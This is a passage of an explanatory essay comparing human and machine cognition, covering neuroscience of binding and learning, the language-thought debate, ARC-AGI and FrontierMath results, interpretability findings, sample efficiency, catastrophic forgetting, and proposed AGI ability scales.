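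Benna and colleagues found similar geometry in a simulated network trained by backpropagation. An abstract format is therefore not unique to living brains, and engineers can produce it without knowing how the hippocampus does.

### How cells bind a rule to new contents

People can follow a huge number of instructions they have never heard before. Courellis gives the example of asking someone to fetch three things. If 1% of the 470,000 entries in a large dictionary name things a person could fetch, there are 4,700 × 4,700 × 4,700 possible requests, or about 100 billion. A brain with 86 billion neurons could not dedicate a neuron to each request. It has to combine a general rule with the objects in each request, a process researchers call binding.

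Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 epilepsy patients to see how the brain combines a question with pictures. Each trial began with a question such as "Older?" or "Bigger?", followed by two pictures in turn. The patient then chose the picture that best answered the question.

Most of the neurons that distinguished the pictures did so regardless of the question. One fired for a biscuit whatever the patient had to decide about it. Other neurons responded to the question and became active again while the patient looked at any of the pictures. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations, such as a train when the question was which image was brighter. The brain therefore seems to combine questions and pictures mainly by activating separate groups of cells together. This needs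 fewer neurons, because the cells that respond to the question of which item is older can work with any picture.

Bausch and colleagues also found signs that the two groups of neurons become linked. After the experiment had paired pictures with questions, the firing of picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, predicted the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later. Strengthened synapses could explain this, but the researchers did not measure synapses directly.

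Some kinds of thought require more than joint activity. If cells for "older", "Anna" and "Ben" are all active, that alone doesn't indicate who is older. In the experiment, the pictures appeared one after the other, so timing could have kept them apart. But to reason that Anna is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Carla, a person has to treat Ben as the younger person in one comparison and the older in the other. Theorists have suggested that brains mark such roles by the timing of spikes or by using different patterns for the same person in different roles. Neither study shows which, if either, is correct. Courellis writes that researchers remain "profoundly ignorant" of how spiking neurons in the human brain carry out flexible thought.

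### Whether thought needs language

LLMs learn mostly from text, so it matters whether people think with language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that they do not. Their main evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Some have lost much of their vocabulary and grammar but can still do mathematics, solve logic problems, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. In healthy people, the brain's language network responds strongly to sentences but not to mathematics or other demanding tasks that don't involve words. The multiple-demand system, another brain network, shows the opposite pattern.

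Evelina Fedorenko also worked on the lesion study with Woolgar and Duncan. In the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Do we need language to think* (2018), Alexandra Woolgar similarly concludes that language is not at the core of sophisticated human reasoning.

This evidence comes from adults, most of whom had used language for decades before their injury. It does not show that a child could learn to reason equally well without language, and Fedorenko and her co-authors call the evidence on development complex and controversial. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that they had gone too far, because people thinking about democracy may rehearse conversations about it. He agreed that people can think without language but said language can enhance thought. His view is compatible with the aphasia evidence, since people may be able to reason without language even if it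 usually helps them.

In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull disagrees more fundamentally. He argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory that language creates thoughts, mainly so that people can communicate with themselves. He would need to explain how people with severe aphasia still solve the problems that Fedorenko and her co-authors describe.

Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* reports an essay in which Benjamin Riley argues that human thinking is largely independent of language, so there is little reason to expect better models of language to become intelligent. His argument is weak where it moves from how a brain is organised to what a machine can learn from text. People write down proofs, plans and arguments, and a network that has to predict the last line of a calculation will do better if it can do the calculation. As *The Larger Language Mistake*,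 a reply to Riley, puts it, language "encodes the functional structures of meaning and cognition" even if the brain handles language and reasoning separately.

An LLM is also not simply a copy of the brain's language network. *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*, a 2025 study by researchers in Switzerland and the United States, found that the match between a model's activity and activity in that network changes considerably during training. A model may learn grammar first and other things later.

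The brain evidence does support a more limited warning, because it shows that people can have fluent language without good reasoning, or the reverse. Kyle Mahowald, who studies language models, made the same point about machines, telling The New York Times that grammatical text "may or may not have coherent underlying thought". In 2024, he suspected that LLMs fell short on reasoning. Finding out whether they still do requires testing their reasoning.

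### Puzzles that require finding a rule

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI, a widely used series of tests that presents puzzles in coloured grids. A solver usually sees three to five pairs of grids, each showing a pattern before and after some change, and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, short red lines act as mirrors, and the solver must draw the reflections of pale blue diamonds. The solver gets two attempts, and every square must be correct.

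Chollet designed the puzzles to need very little knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so in his view a machine that needs enormous preparation to solve a simple puzzle shows less intelligence than a person who solves it at once.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reviews 82 approaches to the ARC-AGI series. On the original puzzles, scores stayed below 20% until 2024, then rose above 96% for the best model. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses rules with more steps and rules that depend on the situation. Vahdati and colleagues report that scores fell by a factor of two to three between the versions, whatever the method, but their own figures show much smaller drops for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Deep Think fell only from about 96% to 84.6%. They also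 write that compositional reasoning (combining several rules) and learning through interaction "remain unsolved".

They also give human performance as 100%. Panels of experts could solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle between them, but the average person who took the test scored 60%. The best model had already passed that average when they wrote the review.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still grids with small games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The best score listed in the review, 13%, came from a 2025 preview with six games. When the full version appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. People can solve all of the games. In July, the foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%.

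In September 2026, the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both came from the same day but used different harnesses, the software that shows a model what is happening in a test and passes on its actions. The 62.7% came from a standard harness that does not favour any company's models, and the foundation treats it as the fair comparison with other models. The harness that produced 99.9% used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the record of earlier events it can draw on.

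The 62.7% score is better for measuring how much models have improved since March, but the 99.9% score matters more for judging functional replacement if customers can use the same setup. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, but acknowledge that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. The gap between the scores suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of a long game rather than finding the rules. The foundation has not claimed that Astra is AGI.

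The gap that Vahdati and colleagues described has therefore narrowed very quickly. In early 2026 it was reasonable for them to say that interactive learning was unsolved, but that is no longer a good description of what machines can do in these games. It is harder to tell whether the same ability carries over to settings without clear levels and goals.

### Mathematics

Mathematics tests longer chains of abstract reasoning. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems whose hardest level is Tier 4. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It published a revised Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026, as it explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised set.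 The model then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two percentages come from different sets of problems, so they do not measure progress exactly. Removing questions with wrong official answers could have raised the score, but could not plausibly explain most of a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

Research also differs from solving problems with known answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). They include work related to the Riemann hypothesis and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, both famous open problems.

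Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and judge whether the result is new and interesting. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The release came a day before the latest reports available in October 2026, too soon for mathematicians to have checked hundreds of papers independently.

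If most of the results hold up, it will be very hard to argue that machines cannot think abstractly in the functional sense, because a model could not have copied a new theorem from its training data. But mathematicians also choose which problems are worth working on, and valid proofs alone are not evidence of who or what made that choice.

### What happens inside the models

Yukang Yang and colleagues examined how LLMs follow abstract rules in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In one kind of task, a model receives groups of words that share a pattern, such as "cup, tree, cup" and "sand, door, sand", and has to complete "lamp, fish, …". The right answer is "lamp", because the last word always repeats the first, whatever the words are.

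Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens:

1. Heads in the early layers label each word by its role in the pattern, so that "cup", "sand" and "lamp" all become something like A, and "tree", "door" and "fish" become B.
2. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of labels, predicting that A follows A, B.
3. Heads in the later layers look up which word currently has the label A and produce "lamp".

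The researchers tested this account by changing activity inside the models. When they transferred activity from these heads between examples with different rules, the models' predictions changed as the account implies. Disabling the heads also made the models worse at the task.

This is a form of binding. The model keeps the rule separate from the words and connects them with temporary labels, much as a programmer can write a formula with *x* before knowing its value. The mechanism developed as the models learned to predict text, without engineers designing it. Researchers can describe in more detail how an LLM applies a simple rule to new words than how a person does.

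The work covers short patterns and analogies, so it does not explain how GPT-6 Astra plays an unfamiliar game or proves a theorem. The labels may be less tidy than the letters A and B suggest, since they are patterns of numbers that can retain some information about the original words. The brain may do the same job in a completely different way.

In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a paper on a workspace-like structure inside LLMs. The term recalls global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately and share a small amount of information at a time through a common workspace. Such a structure could help a model reason by letting several of its processes use a rule that one of them had worked out. But brains and models could share information in similar ways through very different mechanisms, and independent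 researchers would need to look for the same structure in other companies' models.

### Search and heavy training

Critics can accept these scores and still doubt that they show abstract thought. A machine might try huge numbers of possible rules until one fits, or it might have practised on many puzzles that closely resemble the new ones.

Search works well when a rule has few steps. If a program has 100 basic operations, such as rotating a shape or changing its colour, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 two-step combinations, and it can test them all on the example grids. With ten steps there are 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Most of the original ARC-AGI puzzles need only one or two steps, and Vahdati and colleagues report that search could solve many of them given enough computation. OpenAI's o3 model, which made the first major advance on those puzzles, cost about $4,500 per puzzle.

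The winners of the 2025 ARC Prize competition, who worked under strict limits on computing power, needed hundreds of thousands of artificial training examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. For the largest models, Vahdati and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of an improvement comes from better reasoning and how much from training on material resembling the test. The same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3, because developers could train their models on similar games once they knew the format.

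Other results are harder to explain this way. GPT-5.2 Pro solved about 90% of the original puzzles at $12 each, roughly 1/390 of what o3 cost. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel, but that suggests the newer model needed less search to do well. Some very small networks have also made progress. One with 7 million adjustable weights scored 45% on the original puzzles, and another with only 76,000 scored between 20% and 34%. They learned from individual puzzles while solving them, without the vast training that LLMs receive, so some of this ability does not require enormous scale. By comparison, an average online worker solved 77% of a public set of the same puzzles.

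Yang and colleagues found a mechanism that works with words the model has never seen in that pattern, which is further evidence against a purely memorised response. The mechanism still developed through heavy training. Training can make a model memorise examples, but it can also produce a general method for handling new ones, and a score alone is not enough to tell which the model is using.

People also search for solutions. A mathematician may try several approaches before one works, and someone solving an ARC puzzle may reject two or three rules before finding the right one. People consider far fewer possibilities than a computer can. This difference counts against mechanistic replacement, but it matters for functional replacement mainly if the search is too expensive or the machine cannot identify a good answer when it finds one.

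Machines can usually check their answers on these tests of abstract reasoning. A program can compare a proposed rule with the example grids, see whether a move helped in a game, or use the proof checker Lean to verify a proof. A judge deciding whether an old legal principle covers a new kind of contract has no such check.

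## How brains learn, and where machine learning differs

People and machines both have to learn most of what they use to reason and imagine. Both learn largely by changing the strength of connections, but they seem to differ in how they select which connections to change. An LLM also trains on far more words than a child hears, and it normally stops learning when its developer releases it. Researchers disagree about whether these differences will keep machines from doing some human work or only make them more expensive.

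### How a network corrects its mistakes

A tennis player who hits the ball into the net needs to change something, but a huge number of synapses contributed to the shot. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which connections to change after an error, and in which direction. It is hard for a brain because each synapse has access only to what happens nearby. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* compares synapses to ants that do their own jobs without knowing the colony's goals.

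Artificial networks solve the problem with backpropagation. Take a network with one input, one middle unit and one output. The first connection multiplies by 2 and the second by 3, so an input of 1 gives 2 in the middle and 6 at the output. If the right answer is 5, the program corrects the network as follows:

1. It compares the output with the right answer and finds that the output is 1 too high.
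2. It works out how much the second connection matters. The middle unit's value is 2, so lowering this weight slightly lowers the output by twice as much.
3. It goes back to the first connection. The second connection triples any change made there, so lowering the first weight slightly lowers the output by three times as much.
4. It lowers each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's effect. With a step size of 0.05, the second weight falls by 0.05 × 1 × 2 = 0.1, to 2.9, and the first falls by 0.05 × 1 × 3 = 0.15, to 1.85.

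The output is now 1.85 × 2.9 ≈ 5.37, so nearly two-thirds of the error is gone. In an LLM, the program does the same for billions of weights, working backward one layer at a time.

The brain probably does not do exactly this. In step 3, the program used the strength of the second connection to correct the first, but a synapse has no known way to receive information about the strengths of synapses further along. The brain could have a second set of connections running backwards with matching strengths, but *Local processors*, a review of computation in dendrites, gives this need for symmetry as one reason researchers consider backpropagation biologically implausible. A brain also has to keep acting while it learns, whereas backpropagation has separate phases for producing an answer and learning from it, and the program must store the network's activity in between, as *‘Backpropagation and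 the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* points out.

The brain might still do something close to backpropagation. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent errors backwards through connections of random strength, and their networks still learned. If the program in the example above used a fixed 1 in step 3 instead of the 3, the first weight would fall only to 1.95 and the output only to about 5.66, but that is still an improvement. A random number with the wrong sign would push the first weight the wrong way, but over many rounds the forward connections tend to adjust until the random feedback becomes useful.

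Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others suggested in 2020 that the brain's feedback connections, which are common throughout the cortex, change the activity of the neurons they reach rather than carrying errors as such. Each synapse could then estimate its share of the error from the change in activity. Other modellers have proposed ways for forward and backward connections to come to match, including one that relies on spikes (*Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*). These models show that a brain could approximate backpropagation, but not that any brain does.

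### Changing activity before changing synapses

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that the brain works on a different principle from backpropagation. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has injured an ear. It should lower its expectation of hearing the water but still expect to smell salmon.

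Suppose one middle neuron links the sight of the river to the bear's expectations of a sound and a smell, and all the connections and expectations start at 1. Backpropagation weakens the connection from the middle neuron to the expected sound, but it also weakens the one from the river to the middle neuron, which the expected smell depends on. With a step size of 0.2, the expected sound falls to 0.64 and the expected smell to 0.8, even though the bear was right about the smell.

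In what Song and colleagues call prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into a pattern of activity that fits what happened, and then the synapses change to make that pattern easier to produce. In the example, the middle neuron settles at 2/3, the average of three values: 1 predicted from the river, 0 for the missing sound and 1 for the smell. At that level it would predict too little smell, so its connection to the smell grows stronger, which offsets most of the drop in the expected smell. With a step size of 0.5, the expected sound falls by about as much as before, to 0.65, but the expected smell falls only to 0.93.

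In simulations, networks that learned this way did better than networks trained by backpropagation when they had few examples, when they had to update their weights after every example, and when the meaning of their outputs kept changing. Song and colleagues also used small networks to simulate published experiments. In one experiment, people chose between two options, one more likely to bring a reward than the other, and the better option occasionally switched. Brain scans suggested that when one option brought no reward, people raised their estimate of the other. A network using prospective configuration did the same, while a network of the same design trained by backpropagation did not.

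These results make prospective configuration a serious candidate for how brains learn, but nobody has observed a brain's activity settle first and its synapses then change to match. A larger network trained with backpropagation on many tasks with hidden switches might learn to make the same inference. The engineering tests used small image datasets and simple control problems, and the settling step takes a lot of computation, so we don't know whether the advantage would hold in a network the size of an LLM.

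### What researchers have seen in mice

Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, tracked individual synapses while mice learned a new behaviour. The neurons they studied have apical dendrites, which reach towards the surface of the brain, and basal dendrites, which spread around the cell body. Synapses on the apical dendrites grew stronger when they were active together with their neighbours, while those on the basal dendrites grew stronger when they were active as the neuron fired. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing, the basal synapses strengthened less, but the apical ones were unaffected.

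An artificial network typically applies one learning rule to all its connections, but each of these neurons used at least two. The researchers do not yet know how a neuron combines the rules or what it gains from having more than one. As they describe them, neither rule gives a synapse information about whether the mouse's behaviour was successful.

Some of that information may come from signals like dopamine, but the brain broadcasts these to large groups of neurons at once, so they can't direct neighbouring cells to change in opposite ways. In March 2026, MIT reported on an experiment in which Mark Harnett's team looked for more specific signals. The team connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a computer, which gave the mouse a sugary reward when some of them became more active and the others less. The researchers therefore knew whether each neuron's activity needed to rise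 or fall, which nobody knows for a natural skill such as playing the piano. The mice learned the task within a week. As they learned, the dendrites of the two groups of neurons received opposite signals, and when the researchers suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn.

This is good evidence that some cortical neurons receive individual teaching signals, as the units of an artificial network do. It suggests that learning in the brain is more like backpropagation than many neuroscientists expected, but does not show how the brain determines the signal for each neuron. Greedy, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* that feedback between areas of the cortex does this by triggering bursts of firing. They also write that it is "not known" how brain circuits coordinate their changes to support complex behaviour.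 Anyone trying to build a mechanistic replacement for human learning would have to guess how this coordination works.

### How much experience learning takes

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets from a given amount of experience, and here people seem far ahead. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, by one widely used estimate, so a ten-year-old has heard 20 to 70 million. LLMs typically train on trillions, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. Alibaba, for example, says that it trained Qwen3, a family of models released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is 27 trillion words. For a child who hears a lot of speech, the ratio is

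27 trillion ÷ 70 million ≈ 390,000

and for a child who hears little, it is about 1.4 million. The developers of the leading commercial models generally do not publish comparable figures.

The comparison leaves out everything the child sees, touches and does. Yann LeCun has argued that if one counts vision, children take in at least as much data as LLMs. Each optic nerve carries very roughly a megabyte a second. At 14 hours a day, a child is awake for about 184 million seconds in ten years, so the two eyes send the brain about 370 trillion bytes. At four bytes a token, Qwen3's training text comes to about 144 trillion bytes. By this measure, the child has had about two and a half times as much data as Qwen3.

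But most of what reaches the eyes is nearly the same as it was a moment before, while people write down what they think is worth saying. People who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason well, so sight cannot be the main reason children need so few words. Being able to act may matter more. A child who wonders whether a cup will break can drop it, and one who doesn't know a word can ask. An LLM in its initial training has to predict whatever text comes next, whether or not it can learn anything from that text.

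Evolution also gave the child a head start, but the genome is far too small to store as much text as an LLM trains on. Qwen3's training text is nearly 200,000 times the size of the genome. An LLM starts from random weights, so in training it has to acquire some of what a child inherits as well as what a child learns growing up. It also acquires knowledge that no ten-year-old has, such as a working knowledge of contract law and dozens of languages.

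It is therefore fairer to ask how much experience a trained LLM needs to learn something new, and the amount varies a great deal. An LLM can often use an invented word correctly after seeing it defined once, but the winners of the 2025 ARC Prize needed hundreds of thousands of practice puzzles to reach a score well below the average person's.

### Language models with a child's share of words

Researchers can remove one difference by giving a model no more words than a child hears. The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, or to 10 million in a harder class. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) calls 100 million words a human-sized amount. Many of the challenge's tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys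 to the cabinet is missing". A model gets the pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

Small models do surprisingly well on these tests. The organisers of the first challenge reported that the winning models beat some trained on trillions of words. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers (2026)*, one winner of the 2025 challenge learned by filling in hidden words and adjusted which words it hid as training went on. Networks with no built-in grammar seem able to learn much of English grammar, at least, from far less text than LLMs use.

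Bazin and colleagues are more sceptical, finding that models trained on child-sized data still generally fall below human level on tests of syntax. They also doubt that the training resembles a childhood. Entrants may train a model on the same text ten times, so 100 million words can become a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. The text also includes Wikipedia articles and film subtitles, and only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training data was speech directed at children. The tests are also easier than what people face because they pair each incorrect sentence with a correct one, while a person can usually tell that a single sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version.

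Making training more like childhood has not helped much so far. Putting simple sentences before complicated ones does not reliably improve results. *BabyBabelLM (2025)*, which describes a collection of child-scale text in 45 languages, cites a study of English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve the models' grammar. Choshen and colleagues report that no competition entry using pictures beat the organisers' baseline models, and no entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only ones. However, there were few such entries, and captioned photographs provide much less than a child gets from living with other people.

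Choshen and colleagues say that it is also hard to get models this small to learn a new task from examples in a prompt, an ability that makes LLMs useful. This may be the more important result for AGI. The amount of text a child encounters is enough to teach a network a lot of grammar, but with present methods it is not enough to make the network a flexible learner like a ten-year-old.

The 2026 challenge adds Dutch and Chinese, and its results are due at a workshop in Budapest in late October. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge (2026)* describes a separate competition for Chinese held this year.

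### Learning without forgetting

Training a neural network on something new can destroy what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even in a single artificial unit. Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn two tasks. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 1. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 0.

| Training | Weights | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
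|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B only | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B alternately | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training on B alone lowers the first weight to 0, because nothing in that training shows that A depends on it. The unit learns weights that solve both tasks if training continues on both.

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids the problem by having two learning systems. The hippocampus stores each new event quickly, in a pattern of cells that overlaps little with the patterns for other events. It then replays the event many times, partly during sleep, so that the cortex can learn slowly from a mixture of new and old experience. This would explain why, after his operation, H.M. could form no new memories of events but kept many from long before it. Researchers have also found that hippocampal cells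 that fire together while a rat explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps.

The cortex may learn quickly, however, when new information fits existing knowledge. In a 2007 study, Dorothy Tse and colleagues taught rats where to find several flavours of food. Rats that already knew the layout could learn new flavours and places in a single session, and two days later they could remember them without the hippocampus. McClelland later revised the theory to allow for this faster learning in the cortex.

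A better learning rule might also reduce forgetting without a second memory system. Song and colleagues trained networks alternately on two sets of clothing pictures. Networks using prospective configuration forgot less of one set while learning the other than networks using backpropagation. According to Quanta Magazine, Srikanth Ramaswamy's team has suggested reducing forgetting by giving networks something like the information that neuromodulators provide. Shankar and colleagues list lifelong learning without catastrophic forgetting among four critical challenges for brain-inspired AI.

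### How released models cope

Developers mostly avoid forgetting by keeping a released model's weights fixed, so the model relies on its context for anything new. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or nearly six weeks of speech for a child who hears 7 million words a year. That is enough for a long report or a few days of an agent's work, but the model loses the context's contents when the session ends.

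Many systems therefore save notes and put the relevant ones back into the context later. Someone with amnesia could use a diary in the same way to look up facts, such as a client's dislike of phone calls, but could not learn to play the violin by reading about it. An LLM can get more out of notes than a person could, because it can often follow a written procedure without practice. It still has to identify what is worth writing down and find the note when it matters.

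Developers also retrain their models periodically, mixing new data with old. This does roughly what replay does in the theory of the hippocampus and cortex, but over months and for all users at once. It won't teach a model how a particular office works unless someone collects data from that office.

Researchers have tried to let models keep changing their weights. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to rewrite a passage as study material and then train itself on the result. The model then answered 47% of questions correctly without access to the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

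Jessy Lin and colleagues reduced this damage in 2025 by changing only the small set of weights that the model used most for a new fact. Ordinary retraining on new facts cut a model's score on a test of older knowledge by 89%, while their method cut it by 11%. In early 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used a model given worked examples to train a copy that was not given them. They reported that one model learned several skills in turn this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

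These experiments involve a few skills or a limited stream of facts, not years of varied work, so they show progress in reducing forgetting but do not match human learning. Even if the methods improve, developers also have a practical reason to keep weights fixed. They test a model before releasing it, and the results would apply less and less to a model that kept changing with every customer.

### A missing principle or a higher price

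Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks these differences point to a more fundamental one. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, and Sutskever expects that student to have the better career.

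He also considered whether evolution explains the gap. He argued that it might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, because their ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. But those ancestors did not need to program computers. If people also learn programming and mathematics quickly, they probably have a better general learning method, not just better preparation for particular tasks.

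This argument is reasonable, but it may underestimate how much the second student already knew. Someone who starts programming at 18 has had years of practice at following instructions, planning and finding out why things went wrong, and evolution may have prepared people for all of these. The 100 hours are therefore comparable to only the last stage of an LLM's training.

Others can reply that inefficient learning makes an ability more expensive to develop, but not impossible. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, even though it needed trillions of words of training and no mathematician needs that many to learn the subject. The cost per user can also be small. A model that costs $1 billion to train costs $10 per person if 100 million people use it. This reply seems right for abilities that developers can teach with existing text, or with problems a computer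 can generate and check.

Poor sample efficiency limits what a machine can learn to do when too few examples exist. A new employee learns how a firm really works from a few months of meetings, mistakes and corrections, but nobody has a million examples of that firm to train a machine on. A surgeon may see a rare complication twice in a career. If a machine needs a thousand cases and only twenty exist, spending more will not help unless someone can simulate the rest or the machine can apply what it learned elsewhere.

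How much human work is like this depends on how well models can learn from their context and notes after training, and this ability is improving. The steep rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games would be surprising if models lacked a principle they needed for this kind of learning, though some of the rise may come from practice on similar games. The games are also much shorter than a job. A better test would put people and models in the same unfamiliar job for several months, with the same instructions and feedback, and compare how fast they improved. If the models' disadvantage shrank with each generation, that would suggest the problem was mainly cost. If it stayed the same while their other scores rose, Sutskever would probably be right.

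## How much of human cognition machines can now take over

To judge how much of human thinking a machine can replace in the functional sense, we need a list of the abilities that thinking involves. Two groups of researchers have drawn up such lists from the study of human minds to compare machines with people one ability at a time.

### Two lists of human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its abilities. They chose ten broad abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They adapted the tests that psychologists give to people and made each ability worth 10% of a total score. A score of 100% would mean AGI.

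| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

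GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. The memory tests include asking a model the name of someone it met the day before. GPT-5 also got no marks for avoiding made-up facts, which accounts for most of the marks it lost on retrieval.

These scores are out of date because they describe GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Newer models do much better at unfamiliar games, which require some of the reasoning that GPT-5 lacked. They are also far better at advanced mathematics, but the scale can't measure this improvement because GPT-5 already had full marks.

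Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds such as long contexts and search tools "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. For functional replacement, though, a workaround is enough if it produces good enough results. A lawyer who looks up every case may do better work than one who relies on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also object on practical grounds that long contexts require a lot of computation and fail on tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. This counts against functional replacement as long as it remains true.

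Hendrycks and colleagues' list leaves out six of the theory's 16 broad abilities, all of them physical or sensory, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Their definition also leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify as AGI, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. By their definitions, AGI could exist for years before it replaced most workers.

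Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, but they divide up the mind differently. Eight are basic: perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, producing outputs such as speech and movement, controlling one's own behaviour, and monitoring one's own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social understanding, combine several of the eight. To measure all ten, Burnell and colleagues would give machines and a representative sample of adults who had completed secondary school the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. They would then work out what percentage of the adults each machine beats at each ability.

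Burnell and colleagues also expect uneven profiles, but the profiles they show are of hypothetical systems. They say existing tests have large gaps, especially for attention, learning, social understanding and monitoring one's own thinking. A machine could therefore have a weakness in any of these that no one has properly measured.

### When one weakness is enough

An average can hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories. Its speed earns it nine points towards AGI although it can't retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% could still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

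Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculates the scores with formulas that penalise imbalance. Suppose a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another:

- ordinary average: (90 + 10) / 2 = 50%
- geometric mean: √(90 × 10) = 30%
- harmonic mean: 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18%

A system that scored 50% on both would get 50% from all three formulas. Fourati averages the results over a continuous range of formulas, from the harmonic mean to the ordinary average. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 7%.

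Fourati's intermediate figure of 16% for GPT-5 is misleading. It is a geometric mean, which should be zero if any score is zero, but he replaces GPT-5's zero for memory with a tiny positive number. Making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the result to 8%. His overall figure of 24% depends much less on this choice, but it does depend on which formulas he includes.

If AGI requires every ability, the simplest measure is the lowest score, and GPT-5's was 0%. Fourati imagines a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for storing memories. That would raise the ordinary average by only three points, but by my calculation the geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%. People who require every ability should therefore expect AGI to look remote until shortly before it arrives.

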